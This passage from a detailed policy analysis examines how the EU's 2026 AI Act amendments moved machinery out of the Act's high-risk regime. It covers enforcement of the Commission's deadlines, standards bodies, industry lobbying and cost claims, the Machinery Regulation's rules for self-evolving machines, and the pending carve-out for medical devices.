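After Sweden won the case, it waited another two and a half years for the criteria to apply. The Commission consulted national experts at seven meetings between June 2016 and July 2017, according to its explanation of the draft (European Commission, 2017). It adopted the criteria on 4 September 2017, and they applied from 7 June 2018, nearly four and a half years after the deadline (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2100*, 2017). The court could declare the failure unlawful, but it could not write the criteria or fine the Commission. Meanwhile, Parliament had blocked parallel criteria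 for pesticides, as CosmeticOBS reported in *The European Commission has published the criteria to identify endocrine disruptors* (2017). The pesticide criteria applied from 10 November 2018, according to *Assessing endocrine disrupting properties* by the Commission official Berend (2019).

Under this judgment, the three AI formulas differ greatly in enforceability. The machinery duty looks enforceable because the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts, and they "shall apply by" a stated date. The duty for cars and aircraft sets no date and does not require the Commission to adopt anything, so inaction would give no grounds to sue. Article 2(13) falls in between. It sets a date, but the Commission could argue that there is nothing to specify if no product law passes the equivalence test. The preamble supports that argument because it refers only to a power to adopt such acts.

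Even for machinery, a lawsuit would be a slow remedy. If the process took as long as it did for biocides, requirements due in August 2028 would not apply until January 2033. It should be faster for machinery, because the Commission can work from Articles 8 to 15 and does not have to settle a scientific dispute first. Private claimants also have much narrower rights to bring such cases than governments do, so a trade union would probably have to rely on a member state to sue.

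The legislature can also lawfully postpone a deadline. The General Court noted that the legislature had never changed the 2013 deadline and that the Commission had never proposed changing it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, and legislators agreed in July 2026, just before the old date. If the machinery rules fall behind, another postponement seems more likely than a judgment against the Commission.

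Rules are harder to challenge in court for being weak than for being late, but claimants have succeeded on that ground. An energy labelling law required labels to reflect the energy that appliances consume in use. The Commission's delegated act had manufacturers test vacuum cleaners with empty dust containers, and Dyson, which makes bagless models, sued. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that consumption in use was an essential element of the law, and the General Court annulled the act in 2018. By similar reasoning, machinery rules that let a manufacturer test a person detector only in an empty, brightly lit hall would be vulnerable to challenge, because the protection they gave could hardly be consistent with the AI Act.

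### The standards behind the rules

The Commission's rules will mostly consist of goals, and standards committees will decide what those goals mean in practice. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards organisations, for AI standards. Their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, sent the draft of its first standard under the AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), to those organisations for comment in October 2025. They approved it in June 2026 as EN 18286. The Commission gave it legal effect on 14 October, almost three and a half years after requesting standards, by citing it in the Official Journal through an implementing decision listed by Digital Policy Alert.

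EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard that is not specific to any sector and belongs to a wider suite. A company that follows it has useful procedures for managing risks and data, but the standard doesn't specify how often a forklift's camera may miss a person. The delay in standards for the AI system itself also affects products outside the high-risk regime, because machinery manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own.

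CEN and CENELEC faced few consequences for missing the deadlines. A lawsuit like Sweden's can be brought only against EU institutions, and standards bodies accept the Commission's requests voluntarily. Legislators did, however, cite the missing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, by implementing act, if standards are late or neglect fundamental rights. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. It had requested no standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

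The experts on the committees are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies and consultancies. Consumers have some representation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, a European consumer body for standards, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning, but national members cast the votes. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. DIN (2026), the German member, charges at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission on 27 November to improve transparency, which the Ombudsman cannot enforce.

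Access matters because standards contain political choices. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote of the 2021 draft that the real rule-making would arguably take place in standardisation. Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, requires that the risk left over after safety measures be "judged to be acceptable", but does not say who judges. If a standard for person detectors in warehouses allows one miss in ten thousand encounters, the committee that wrote it has decided how much danger workers must accept. If the standard limits only the overall rate, the committee has also accepted that most of the misses may involve people who crouch or use wheelchairs.

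Defenders of the system reply that legislators lack the technical knowledge to specify the lighting, distances and clothing for a camera test, and that a statute with those details would be out of date before the next amendment. Standards are also voluntary, and a member state or Parliament can formally object to one. These are good reasons to let engineers design the test, but weaker reasons to let them choose the pass mark, which doesn't depend on knowing how a camera works. The Commission could set a maximum miss rate in the machinery rules and let the committee decide how to measure it.

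## Who asked for the 2026 changes, and why?

The European Commission has to write AI requirements for machinery because of a compromise it did not propose. Its draft of the Digital Omnibus on AI kept machinery and all other Section A products under the AI Act's high-risk rules, and mostly gave companies more time to comply. The European Parliament then voted to move all of Section A to Section B. The Council of the EU, where national governments sit, objected, and the two institutions agreed to move only machinery.

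### What industry and its critics wanted before the proposal

Much of the early argument about the AI Act concerned its cost. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The estimate drew on a study that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had done for the Commission, but CEPS's researchers called the result "grossly exaggerated". CEPS explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the Center had applied compliance costs to all AI investment, although the researchers expected only about a tenth of AI systems to be high-risk.

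DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include global companies and national industry federations, backed the Act's aims and its focus on high-risk uses in its *AI Act trilogues* (2023), during the final talks on the original text. But by June 2025, it was asking legislators in its *Digital simplification package* (2025) to stop applying the Act directly to products such as machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. Under its proposal, the Commission could then add AI requirements to those products' own laws "when necessary". *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called in the name of German industry for excluding Annex I altogether.

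On 9 July 2025, 43 associations, including BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, and EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, asked three commissioners not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

### From proposal to law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until standards and other support were ready. Its draft left the two lists in Annex I unchanged. A month later, in a separate reform of medical device law, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B. Trade associations noticed the inconsistency at once. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) cited the device proposal as confirming what industry had long argued, and asked for comparable products to be treated the same way.

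On 12 March 2026, 48 associations signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which asked Parliament and the Council to move products with their own safety laws from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The signatories included MedTech Europe, the German electrical industry federation ZVEI, and the Federation of German Industries (BDI). Carmakers and railway manufacturers signed too, although their products were already in Section B. The statement also asked for a separate, quick law that would only postpone the deadlines, as legislators had done for sustainability reporting in 2025. Legislators instead kept the postponement and the dispute over Annex I in one bill, which they had to finish by 2 August 2026.

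Parliament adopted its position on 26 March and gave industry nearly everything it had asked for on Annex I. Its amendments, published as *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), also defined a safety function more narrowly than the final law does. AI would have had a safety function only where the product needed the AI to comply with safety law. A forklift camera that warned drivers about people nearby would not have had one if no rule required the warning, though it should under the final law.

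Opposition grew around the time of the vote. The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) wrote to the federal labour minister on 23 March that the move would take protection away from people who work beside machines. On 7 April, 32 organisations published an open letter against it, including BEUC, EDRi, and the European associations of doctors and hospitals, whose members use many of the devices in question. DIGITALEUROPE published a point-by-point reply two days later, and its *Q&A* (2026) is the fullest statement of the industry case. The *Q&A* lists "parts of the Commission" among the opponents, so some Commission officials were defending the general approach while the Commission's device proposal abandoned it.

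At the Hannover Messe trade fair in April, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz appeared with Siemens executives and called for freeing industrial AI from the EU's "regulatory straightjacket", according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. Other governments initially disagreed, and on 23 April the member states rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). The talks with Parliament collapsed over this question on 28 April.

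Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May after about nine hours of talks, according to *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) by the British trade association techUK. The Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) records that national ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May. The European Parliament announced that it had approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June.

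| | Position on Annex I | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Keep Section A as it was and postpone the duties; in a separate bill, move medical devices | Postponement, with fixed dates instead of a condition; devices stayed in Section A |
| Parliament | Move all of Section A to Section B; narrow the idea of a safety function | Machinery moved; a less drastic narrowing; a power to switch off individual duties for the other products |
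| Council | Keep Section A | Eleven of the twelve laws stayed |

### How far lobbying explains the result

Siemens declared an interest in an "innovation- and business-friendly" application of the Act in the German lobby register in June 2024 (Lobbyregister's *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des EU AI Act*). BDI registered its lobbying on the Act in Lobbyregister's *Weiterentwicklung des Rechtsrahmens im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Act)* (2026), four days after Parliament's vote. Siemens's entry in the Lobbyregister (2026) lists 39 memberships, including the machinery federation VDMA and Bitkom, the digital industry association that signed the March letter. A large manufacturer can therefore press the same point under several names, so 48 signatures do not represent 48 independent opinions.

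VDMA welcomed Merz's call during the talks because it feared double regulation of AI in machines, according to its statement in plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that MedTech Europe, DIGITALEUROPE and COCIR, the medical imaging industry's association, directly approached Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors.

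We can only infer whether any of this changed the law. Parliament's position matched the associations' request, and after the deal DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said that this was what happened "when legislators listen to industry". But associations have good reason to claim victories to their members. They also lobbied to carve out medical devices and radio equipment, and failed, so their lobbying can't be the whole reason machinery was carved out.

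Two other explanations fit the difference better. MedTech Europe attributes the exemption for industrial AI to "sustained pressure from Germany". It was explaining its own defeat, but its account is consistent with Merz's public intervention and the Council's change of position between 23 April and 7 May. The other explanation is legal. Unlike the other Section A laws, the Machinery Regulation already had a few rules on AI, so it was the easiest to defend as a substitute. The record doesn't show how much each explanation mattered.

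When von der Leyen later chose an AI envoy with links to Siemens, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak objected that "they fought hard against AI rules for themselves". That is a fair description of the public campaign for a carve-out, but it doesn't show whether the campaign decided the outcome.

Germany had also proposed a milder change, which DIGITALEUROPE describes as a lex specialis proposal. Sector rules would take precedence over the AI Act where the two overlap, but unlike Parliament's version, the proposal would have kept the Act's duties wherever sector law had no rule of its own.

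### The case for sectoral treatment

The simplest form of the industry argument, that manufacturers had to put the same product through two separate conformity assessments, was wrong about the law. DIGITALEUROPE makes this claim near the start of its reply, saying the two procedures "cannot be merged into one", but a few pages later it correctly describes the single procedure under Article 43(3) of the AI Act.

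The better argument is that requirements overlap within that single assessment. Article 43(3) adds every AI requirement in full, even where product law already demands much the same thing, and before 2026 nobody had the power to remove the repetition. A manufacturer might have to apply two definitions of a significant change to the same software update and get two answers. ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) adds that industrial AI usually sells in much smaller numbers than consumer products, so the cost per unit is higher. At €40,000 per product, a company that sells twenty machines has to recover €2,000 on each.

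Assessors are also scarce. DIGITALEUROPE cites an estimate from the medical device assessors' association that only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act. A company whose assessor does not seek designation has to find another or wait. Late standards make the shortage worse, because more manufacturers then need an assessor. This is a serious practical problem, but the evidence comes from medical devices, which stayed in Section A, while machinery left.

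Another argument for a more sectoral approach is that engineers who have spent years on guards, light barriers and emergency stops know where a person detector is likely to matter, and sector committees can write tests for those situations. Manufacturers were not the only supporters. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief that drew on 15 interviews, recommended the approach as a way to untangle overlapping rules while keeping strong safeguards.

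The weak point in the case for the changes is what would have replaced the AI Act's duties. In April 2026 DIGITALEUROPE insisted that all high-risk obligations would remain and only the "procedural channel" would change. But in a June 2025 paper it had asked for AI requirements in sector law only "when necessary". In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (March 2026), Bonefeld-Dahl still wrote of adjusting sector laws for AI "if necessary" and saw no evidence of harm that would justify tight oversight. Moving a duty to sector law is a very different request from moving it only if someone later finds it necessary. Parliament's text was closer to the second request because, as TÜV AI.Lab pointed out, it did not require anyone to write the replacement rules.

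In Bonefeld-Dahl's best example, animals kept setting off a factory's safety light barriers at night and stopping production. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but dropped it after looking at the AI Act's requirements for documentation, evidence on bias, security tests and monitoring. This was a real loss, since a good camera would have kept the line running. But the camera would have decided when the machine need not stop, and if it mistook a crouching worker for a dog, the machine would keep running. Few products seem to need evidence about errors more. One item on the company's list, the data protection impact assessment, comes from data protection law, so no change to Annex I would have removed it.

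### Where the €600,000 comes from

On the day of the deal, DIGITALEUROPE claimed in *AI omnibus* (2026) that moving machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer "up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs". Its source for the number is Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), *European AI Standards*, a study published with the German AI Association. Kilian sits on that association's board and runs a company that tests AI.

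Kilian and his co-authors interviewed 23 organisations, in fields from medical technology and manufacturing to publishing and defence, mainly about technical standards. Bonefeld-Dahl lists the parts of the total in a reference: €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. In the study these amounts come from different companies:

- Some AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff.
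- One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000.
- Companies in legal technology reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000.

The €600,000 figure is the sum of the three, using the upper end of the last. No company in the study reported that total. The legal technology firms' annual costs probably include staff, in which case the sum counts staff twice, and legal software is not a product under Annex I. Kilian and colleagues themselves put the cost at €100,000 to €300,000 a year, which they say "might seem reasonable for high-risk AI system providers". They were worried about companies outside the high-risk category that would feel pressure to comply anyway.

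The joint industry letter, dated one day before Bonefeld-Dahl's article, explains the same €600,000 differently, as the cost of staff, certification, and 10 to 20 per cent of management's time. Staff and certification come to about €300,000. For management's time to make up the rest, a firm would need to pay its managers at least €1.5 million a year in total, which is a lot for the 50-person company that Bonefeld-Dahl has in mind. The €600,000 may also include the €319,000 that the letter attributes to the Commission, but the letter does not say so.

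Describing the costs as "duplicative" is a bigger problem than the sum itself. The interviewees were estimating the cost of complying with the AI Act, but only the work that product law already requires is duplicate. If machinery law did not require a machine maker to test a person detector for bias, that testing was not duplicate work. The move to Section B does not remove the remaining costs either, because matching requirements are due in machinery law. The Bavarian business association vbw told its members this in its *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

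The Commission's own estimates are much lower for most established manufacturers. According to ZVEI, the Commission expects costs of up to €319,000 for a single high-risk product, but only €23,850 to €40,400 where the company can reuse systems it already has, such as risk management. That lower range is 4 to 7 per cent of €600,000. ZVEI thinks the true cost is higher.

Quality management explains much of the gap. CEPS estimated in 2021 that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from nothing, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said at the time that it would be "misleading" to count this cost because most companies that make AI systems already had a quality management system. That is plausible for an established machine builder but much less so for a start-up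 with ten employees, so the smallest firms have the best grounds for complaint. Moving to Section B may not help them much, since the new machinery rules must cover quality management too.

DIGITALEUROPE's headline figure for the whole economy, €31 billion over five years, appears to rest on the same number. The total would be €31 billion if 23,000 firms, about 1 per cent of the 2.2 million manufacturers that DIGITALEUROPE says the estimate covers, each paid the maximum of €600,000 at the start and €150,000 a year for five years. If they paid €40,000 at the start instead, the total would be about €18 billion, which still assumes the maximum annual cost.

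### The case against

Opponents of the move made the usual argument for a general law, that AI fails in much the same way whatever product it is in. TÜV AI.Lab argued that to cover those failures through sector law, lawmakers would have to write the same duties into twelve laws and keep them aligned.

Industry answered that Section B already worked for cars and aircraft, and that national authorities would interpret the AI Act differently anyway. The second point is fair. But the "single compliance pathway" manufacturers wanted is single only for a company that makes one kind of product. A firm that sells the same camera for forklifts, lifts and cars may face three pathways. Parliament tried to limit the divergence with a provision that sector rules should not go beyond the AI Act. That would have stopped a sector from being stricter than the Act, but it would not have helped a worker whose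 sector is too lax.

A carve-out can remove rules that other laws depend on, as the case of toys shows. In 2025 the EU adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation, which will replace the old directive from August 2030. TÜV AI.Lab found that the regulation sets no AI requirements of its own because its preamble refers to the AI Act for them. If Parliament's version had become law, the AI Act's requirements would not have applied directly to toys, even though the drafters of the toy law had relied on them.

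TÜV AI.Lab also predicted a regulatory gap of five to ten years because it expected new sector laws to take effect only in the early to mid-2030s. This was probably too pessimistic. The AI Act's own duties for products start only in August 2028, so the extra delay on TÜV AI.Lab's dates would have been closer to three to seven years, and DIGITALEUROPE was right that delegated acts are faster than new legislation. The objection still applied to Parliament's text, which set no date. The final law's deadline for machinery addresses much of it on paper.

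The argument about precedent has held up best. BEUC warned after the deal that the Commission could now take more AI out of the Act without new legislation, according to Köver (2026), *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The power in Article 2(13) is narrower, because it covers only individual duties. But the associations had been using each exception to argue for the next one. They cited the exception for cars to argue for one for machinery, and the Commission's plan for medical devices to argue for everything else. On the day of the deal, Bitkom welcomed the result in *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) but said it fell short of what was possible and necessary, and MedTech Europe named the revision of device law as the next opportunity to seek what it had just been refused.

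## What governs AI in machinery until 2028?

Until 2 August 2028, machinery law governs the safety of AI in machines. That law changes on 20 January 2027, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a directive from 2006. No forklift manufacturer has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements today, and none would have had to before 2 August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A, because legislators postponed the high-risk rules to that date for AI in every kind of product. They also gave the Commission until then to get matching requirements into force in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which lists the health and safety requirements for machines.

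### Rules for machines that learn

The new regulation covers AI mostly through its rules on machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as this behaviour develops after sale. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, it must also show operators what it is about to do and why, in a form they can understand.

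Some requirements apply whether or not a machine learns. Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks, and manufacturers must protect safety software against tampering. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

The European Parliament and Council also wrote two logging duties into Annex III. Every machine must be able to record interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and to keep that record for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also record data on the decisions of their safety software and keep that data for a year. Both logs exist "exclusively" to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

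The strictest rule is that a notified body must assess, before sale, any safety component that evolves through machine learning, and any such system that a manufacturer builds into its own machine. Manufacturers can't avoid this outside check by following harmonised standards, as they can for circular saws. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for products, because it only adds AI requirements to whatever check the product's own law prescribes. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers with certificates under the old directive may keep them until they expire, but will need a supplementary certificate if the new AI rules apply to their product.

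### Does a trained camera "evolve"?

Much depends on what "self-evolving" means, which nobody has settled. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* summarises a position paper in which four manufacturers' associations, including those for construction equipment and for handling equipment such as forklifts, complained about this uncertainty. The term could cover any system that acquired its behaviour through machine learning, or only systems that keep learning after sale. The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrower reading, as does Annex III, which refers to an "intended evolution" of behaviour.

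On the narrow reading, a manufacturer can avoid most of the AI rules by training a person detector in the factory and then freezing it. Freezing the detector doesn't fix flaws in its training, so it can still miss a crouching worker.

The narrow reading also affects the rules that start in 2028. The Commission must write requirements only for AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which covers AI only if product law requires an outside assessment. A detector that a supplier sells separately is on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that may need one, so it would be high-risk however it learns. But ordinary forklifts are not on the list. If a forklift manufacturer develops its own detector and freezes it, the narrow reading would take the detector out of the high-risk class, so the new requirements would not apply. The carve-out did not create this gap, because Article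 6(1) would have left out the same forklift even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

An expert group, which has a subgroup on AI, is drafting a guide to the regulation for the Commission. The guide may settle the question in practice, but it won't bind a court.

### Testing the unions' claim

Ståhl and Romani wrote for the European Trade Union Confederation in August 2026 that the Machinery Regulation contains "no equivalent AI-specific obligations". The comparison below shows where they are right.

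| AI Act duty | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk assessment before sale, including foreseeable changes in a self-evolving machine |
| Training data and bias | No quality requirement; the technical file describes the data behind sensor-controlled safety functions, where appropriate |
| Logs | Software versions and interventions for five years; safety decisions of self-evolving machines for one year |
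| Human oversight | Emergency stop on most machines; people must be able to correct self-evolving ones |
| Robustness and cybersecurity | Protection against faults, tampering and foreseeable attacks |
| Quality management | Procedures to keep series production compliant; a full quality system only if the manufacturer chooses that route to certification |
| Monitoring after sale | Sample tests and a complaints register, if the manufacturer judges them appropriate or necessary |
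| Incident reports | Duty to inform authorities if the manufacturer believes that a machine breaks the rules and is dangerous |

The unions' claim is not literally true. The regulation has several obligations specific to AI, and it requires logs of safety decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires providers to keep logs for six months. But the claim holds for training data and bias, and largely for quality management and monitoring. For frozen systems, it may be almost entirely true.

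Incident reporting duties in the AI Act and machinery law look similar on paper but can work differently. Under the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a link between the incident and its system, whether or not the system met the rules. Under machinery law, a manufacturer who believes that its forklift complies has no duty to report an accident in which it ran someone over. Authorities can act against a compliant machine that turns out to be dangerous, but only if they learn of the danger.

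The unions' earlier position also weakens the broad claim. In November 2025 the confederation (ETUC) wrote that the Machinery Regulation "sufficiently lays out the requirements" for machines with self-evolving behaviour. It was opposing the four associations, which wanted to postpone the outside checks by at least two years. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because in 2025 the AI Act was still going to add its own duties. Together they suggest that the unions mainly object to losing those extra duties.

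In Ståhl and Romani's forklift story, nobody can find out why the system failed to brake. From January 2027, a self-evolving forklift would have to keep the relevant record, but only an authority could demand it. The AI Act would have required the warehouse to keep logs, but it doesn't give workers a right to read them either.

### What the delay cost and what the move cost

Machinery manufacturers are temporarily without AI-specific duties almost entirely because the high-risk rules were postponed. Ståhl and Romani blame the removal of machinery from Section A, but the rules were also delayed by a year for lifts, toys and medical devices, so workers would have lost that year even if machinery had stayed in Section A. Before August 2028, removing machinery from Section A can take away only the AI Act's general rules, such as the bans and the Article 4 duty to support staff's AI literacy.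 On the literal reading of Article 2(2), these no longer apply to high-risk AI in machinery.

The move does create uncertainty in the meantime. A lift manufacturer can read Articles 8 to 15 today and start designing for them, while a forklift manufacturer is preparing for rules that the Commission hasn't written. The forklift manufacturer's safest course is to design for the AI Act anyway, since the new rules must reflect it, but that would bring forward some of the costs that the carve-out was supposed to save.

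If the Commission is late, lifts will have AI rules after 2 August 2028 but forklifts will have only those in the table, solely because of the move.

For older models, the move could even improve protection. The AI Act exempts unchanged models that are already on sale, whereas EU product law normally requires each machine to meet the rules in force when the manufacturer first supplies it. A forklift designed in 2026 that leaves the factory in September 2028 would have to meet whatever Annex III of the Machinery Regulation then requires, unless the Commission includes an exemption in its rules. A lift with equally old AI could remain exempt from the AI Act's requirements for years.

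### What the transfer could lose

The legislators told the Commission to reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, where they fit awkwardly. Annex III contains requirements for the "design and construction" of machines, which a manufacturer must meet in order to sell them, while a duty to report an accident three years later concerns the conduct of a company. A manufacturer could argue that an authority has no basis for withdrawing a well-designed machine just because its maker filed a report late. The counterargument seems stronger, because legislators expressly ordered the transfer and Annex III already reaches beyond the sale through its five-year logs. Still, the Commission would do well to draft these duties so that they don't depend on that argument.

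Fines will vary more between countries. The AI Act sets common ceilings for breaches of the high-risk rules, but the Machinery Regulation leaves the amounts to member states, which must make penalties "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and may use criminal law for serious breaches. One country could therefore prosecute a manufacturer for a breach that another would punish with a modest fine. Manufacturers in strict countries may be worse off than under the AI Act.

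Article 85 of the AI Act, which lets anyone complain to an authority about a breach, won't cover machinery rules. This matters less than it first appears to, because general EU law on market surveillance already requires authorities to follow up complaints about dangerous or non-compliant products. A forklift driver, for example, can still complain to an authority.

Access to information is a bigger loss. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act. If people with dark skin suspected that a lift's door camera often missed them, an equality authority could ask for the test results. For a forklift's camera, the authority would need another legal basis, because the manufacturer would keep its documents under machinery law.

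Different authorities may also come to read the same words differently. During the negotiations, the presidency of the Council of the EU (2026) warned in an April note that moving all the product laws to Section B would bring "legal fragmentation". Legislators moved only one, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Commission consults an expert group on machinery, but the European Artificial Intelligence Board on the AI Act. In time, the same camera could face a stricter reading of "robustness" in a lift than in a forklift.

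Common standards should limit the drift for the first few years, because the European Union lets machinery manufacturers rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own. This helps little today, since the only such standard with legal effect covers quality management, which Annex III does not yet require. Ståhl and Romani point out more generally that a standard can explain how to meet a duty but can't create one.

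### Writing the new rules

Ståhl and Romani reported in August 2026 that the Commission had begun work on the amendment. No draft text appears to be public yet. Parliament and the Council can take up to four months to object, so the Commission has to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If it waits until then, manufacturers could have as little as four months to comply after seeing the adopted text, and notified bodies would have the same four months to prepare to assess them.

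This is why the unions want the Commission to act well before the deadline, with a timetable, milestones and a public account of how it transfers each safeguard. They fear a "watered-down version", and they argue that those who design, make and deploy the machines should be responsible for new risks at work. If the driver in the forklift story had been slower to brake by hand, an employer with no record of the system's failure might well have blamed him.

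During the negotiations, the manufacturers' association DIGITALEUROPE insisted that every obligation would survive the move. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, similarly describes the legislators' aim as reorganising the duties. It adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes, and that machines must meet the existing safety requirements in the meantime.

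The unions have some reason for caution, given the machinery makers' record. In 2025 the four associations wanted the outside checks on self-evolving AI to start at least 24 months after the expert group had finished interpreting the rules. Nobody knew when that would be, so ETUC objected that the delay had no fixed end. The associations had a fair point too, because manufacturers have to choose their software architecture early and need to know by then whether a notified body will examine it. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason.

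They still want to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect, and they estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million per machine platform. In April 2026 the European Commission told them that it foresaw no delay. ETUC objected that if protected and unprotected machines went on sale in the same year, buyers would later struggle to tell them apart.

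## Will medical devices leave the AI Act too?

Medical devices are still under the AI Act's high-risk rules because Parliament and the Council kept them in Section A of Annex I in July 2026. Manufacturers whose devices contain high-risk AI must therefore comply with Articles 8 to 15 and the related duties from 2 August 2028. But a separate bill the Commission proposed in December 2025 would move devices to Section B, and it advanced in both institutions in December 2026. If it becomes law before August 2028, device makers will never have had to meet the high-risk requirements.

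### The second bill

Two 2017 regulations govern this industry, one on medical devices and one on in vitro diagnostics. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would rewrite both, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. The Commission's evaluation found that the 2017 rules had made devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost, and that some innovative and niche products were becoming harder to get. According to a paper of the French Sénat, 60 per cent of health professionals told the Commission that they had faced a risk of shortages between 2022 and 2024. The Commission expects its changes to save more than €3 billion a year, but it did not carry out an impact assessment because it saw no viable alternatives to its measures.

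One article of the bill moves both device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Commission's summary of the bill covers this change in a single line of a table. A new Article 5(7) of the medical devices regulation lets the Commission add requirements for "emerging risks or technologies" by delegated act. Under Article 5(8), when it does so for devices with high-risk AI, it "shall take into account" the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.

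The device bill uses the formula that already covers cars and aircraft, which sets no deadline. Seven months later, legislators gave machinery a stronger formula, so the device bill now looks dated even as a model for a carve-out.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

National governments disagreed over details in the summer, but few seem to have objected to the principle. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several of them supported a single set of rules for AI in devices, outside most of the AI Act. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements for the sector, but governments also questioned several of the new powers to change requirements by delegated act. These two positions are in tension, because the Commission would set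 replacement rules for AI mainly through a delegated act under Article 5(7).

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the position as largely the Commission's proposal with certain changes. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, responded on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The Council adopted its position on 8 December, and TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticised it for lowering the safety requirements for AI. Both institutions therefore seem to have kept the exemption in some form.

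This is quite a change for the Council, which insisted in the spring on keeping devices in Section A. Much of the change is probably political. Health ministers are handling the device bill, and they hear more about missing products than about the structure of AI law.

Parliament as a whole still has to settle its position, and as of June it planned to do so in early 2027. Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a common text and each approve it. In July, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported that the talks could start at the end of the year. The Commission had wanted a political agreement by the end of 2026, but that now looks out of reach.

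The date the move takes effect matters as much as the date it is adopted. The Commission's draft delays provisions that companies need time to prepare for and applies the others as soon as the law enters into force. Moving two entries from one list to another needs no preparation, so the AI Act's duties could disappear at once, while the rules meant to replace them would take years. To prevent this, Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, asked legislators to delay the move's effect until specific rules for AI in devices are in force. If the bill becomes law in 2027, patients would not notice a difference before August 2028, when the AI Act's duties were due to apply. From then on, they would rely on device law alone.

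### What device law already covers

Device law is the strongest of the sector laws in Section A, and in some respects it demands more than the AI Act. Manufacturers must carry out a clinical evaluation, gathering and assessing evidence, normally from patients, that the device is safe and does what they claim. The AI Act has no equivalent. It requires providers to test accuracy against measures they set beforehand, but a system can be very accurate on stored images and still not help patients.

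| Duty | Device regulations today | Compared with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the product works | Clinical evaluation, updated after sale | Covered, and stricter |
| Quality management | Full system for manufacturers | Covered |
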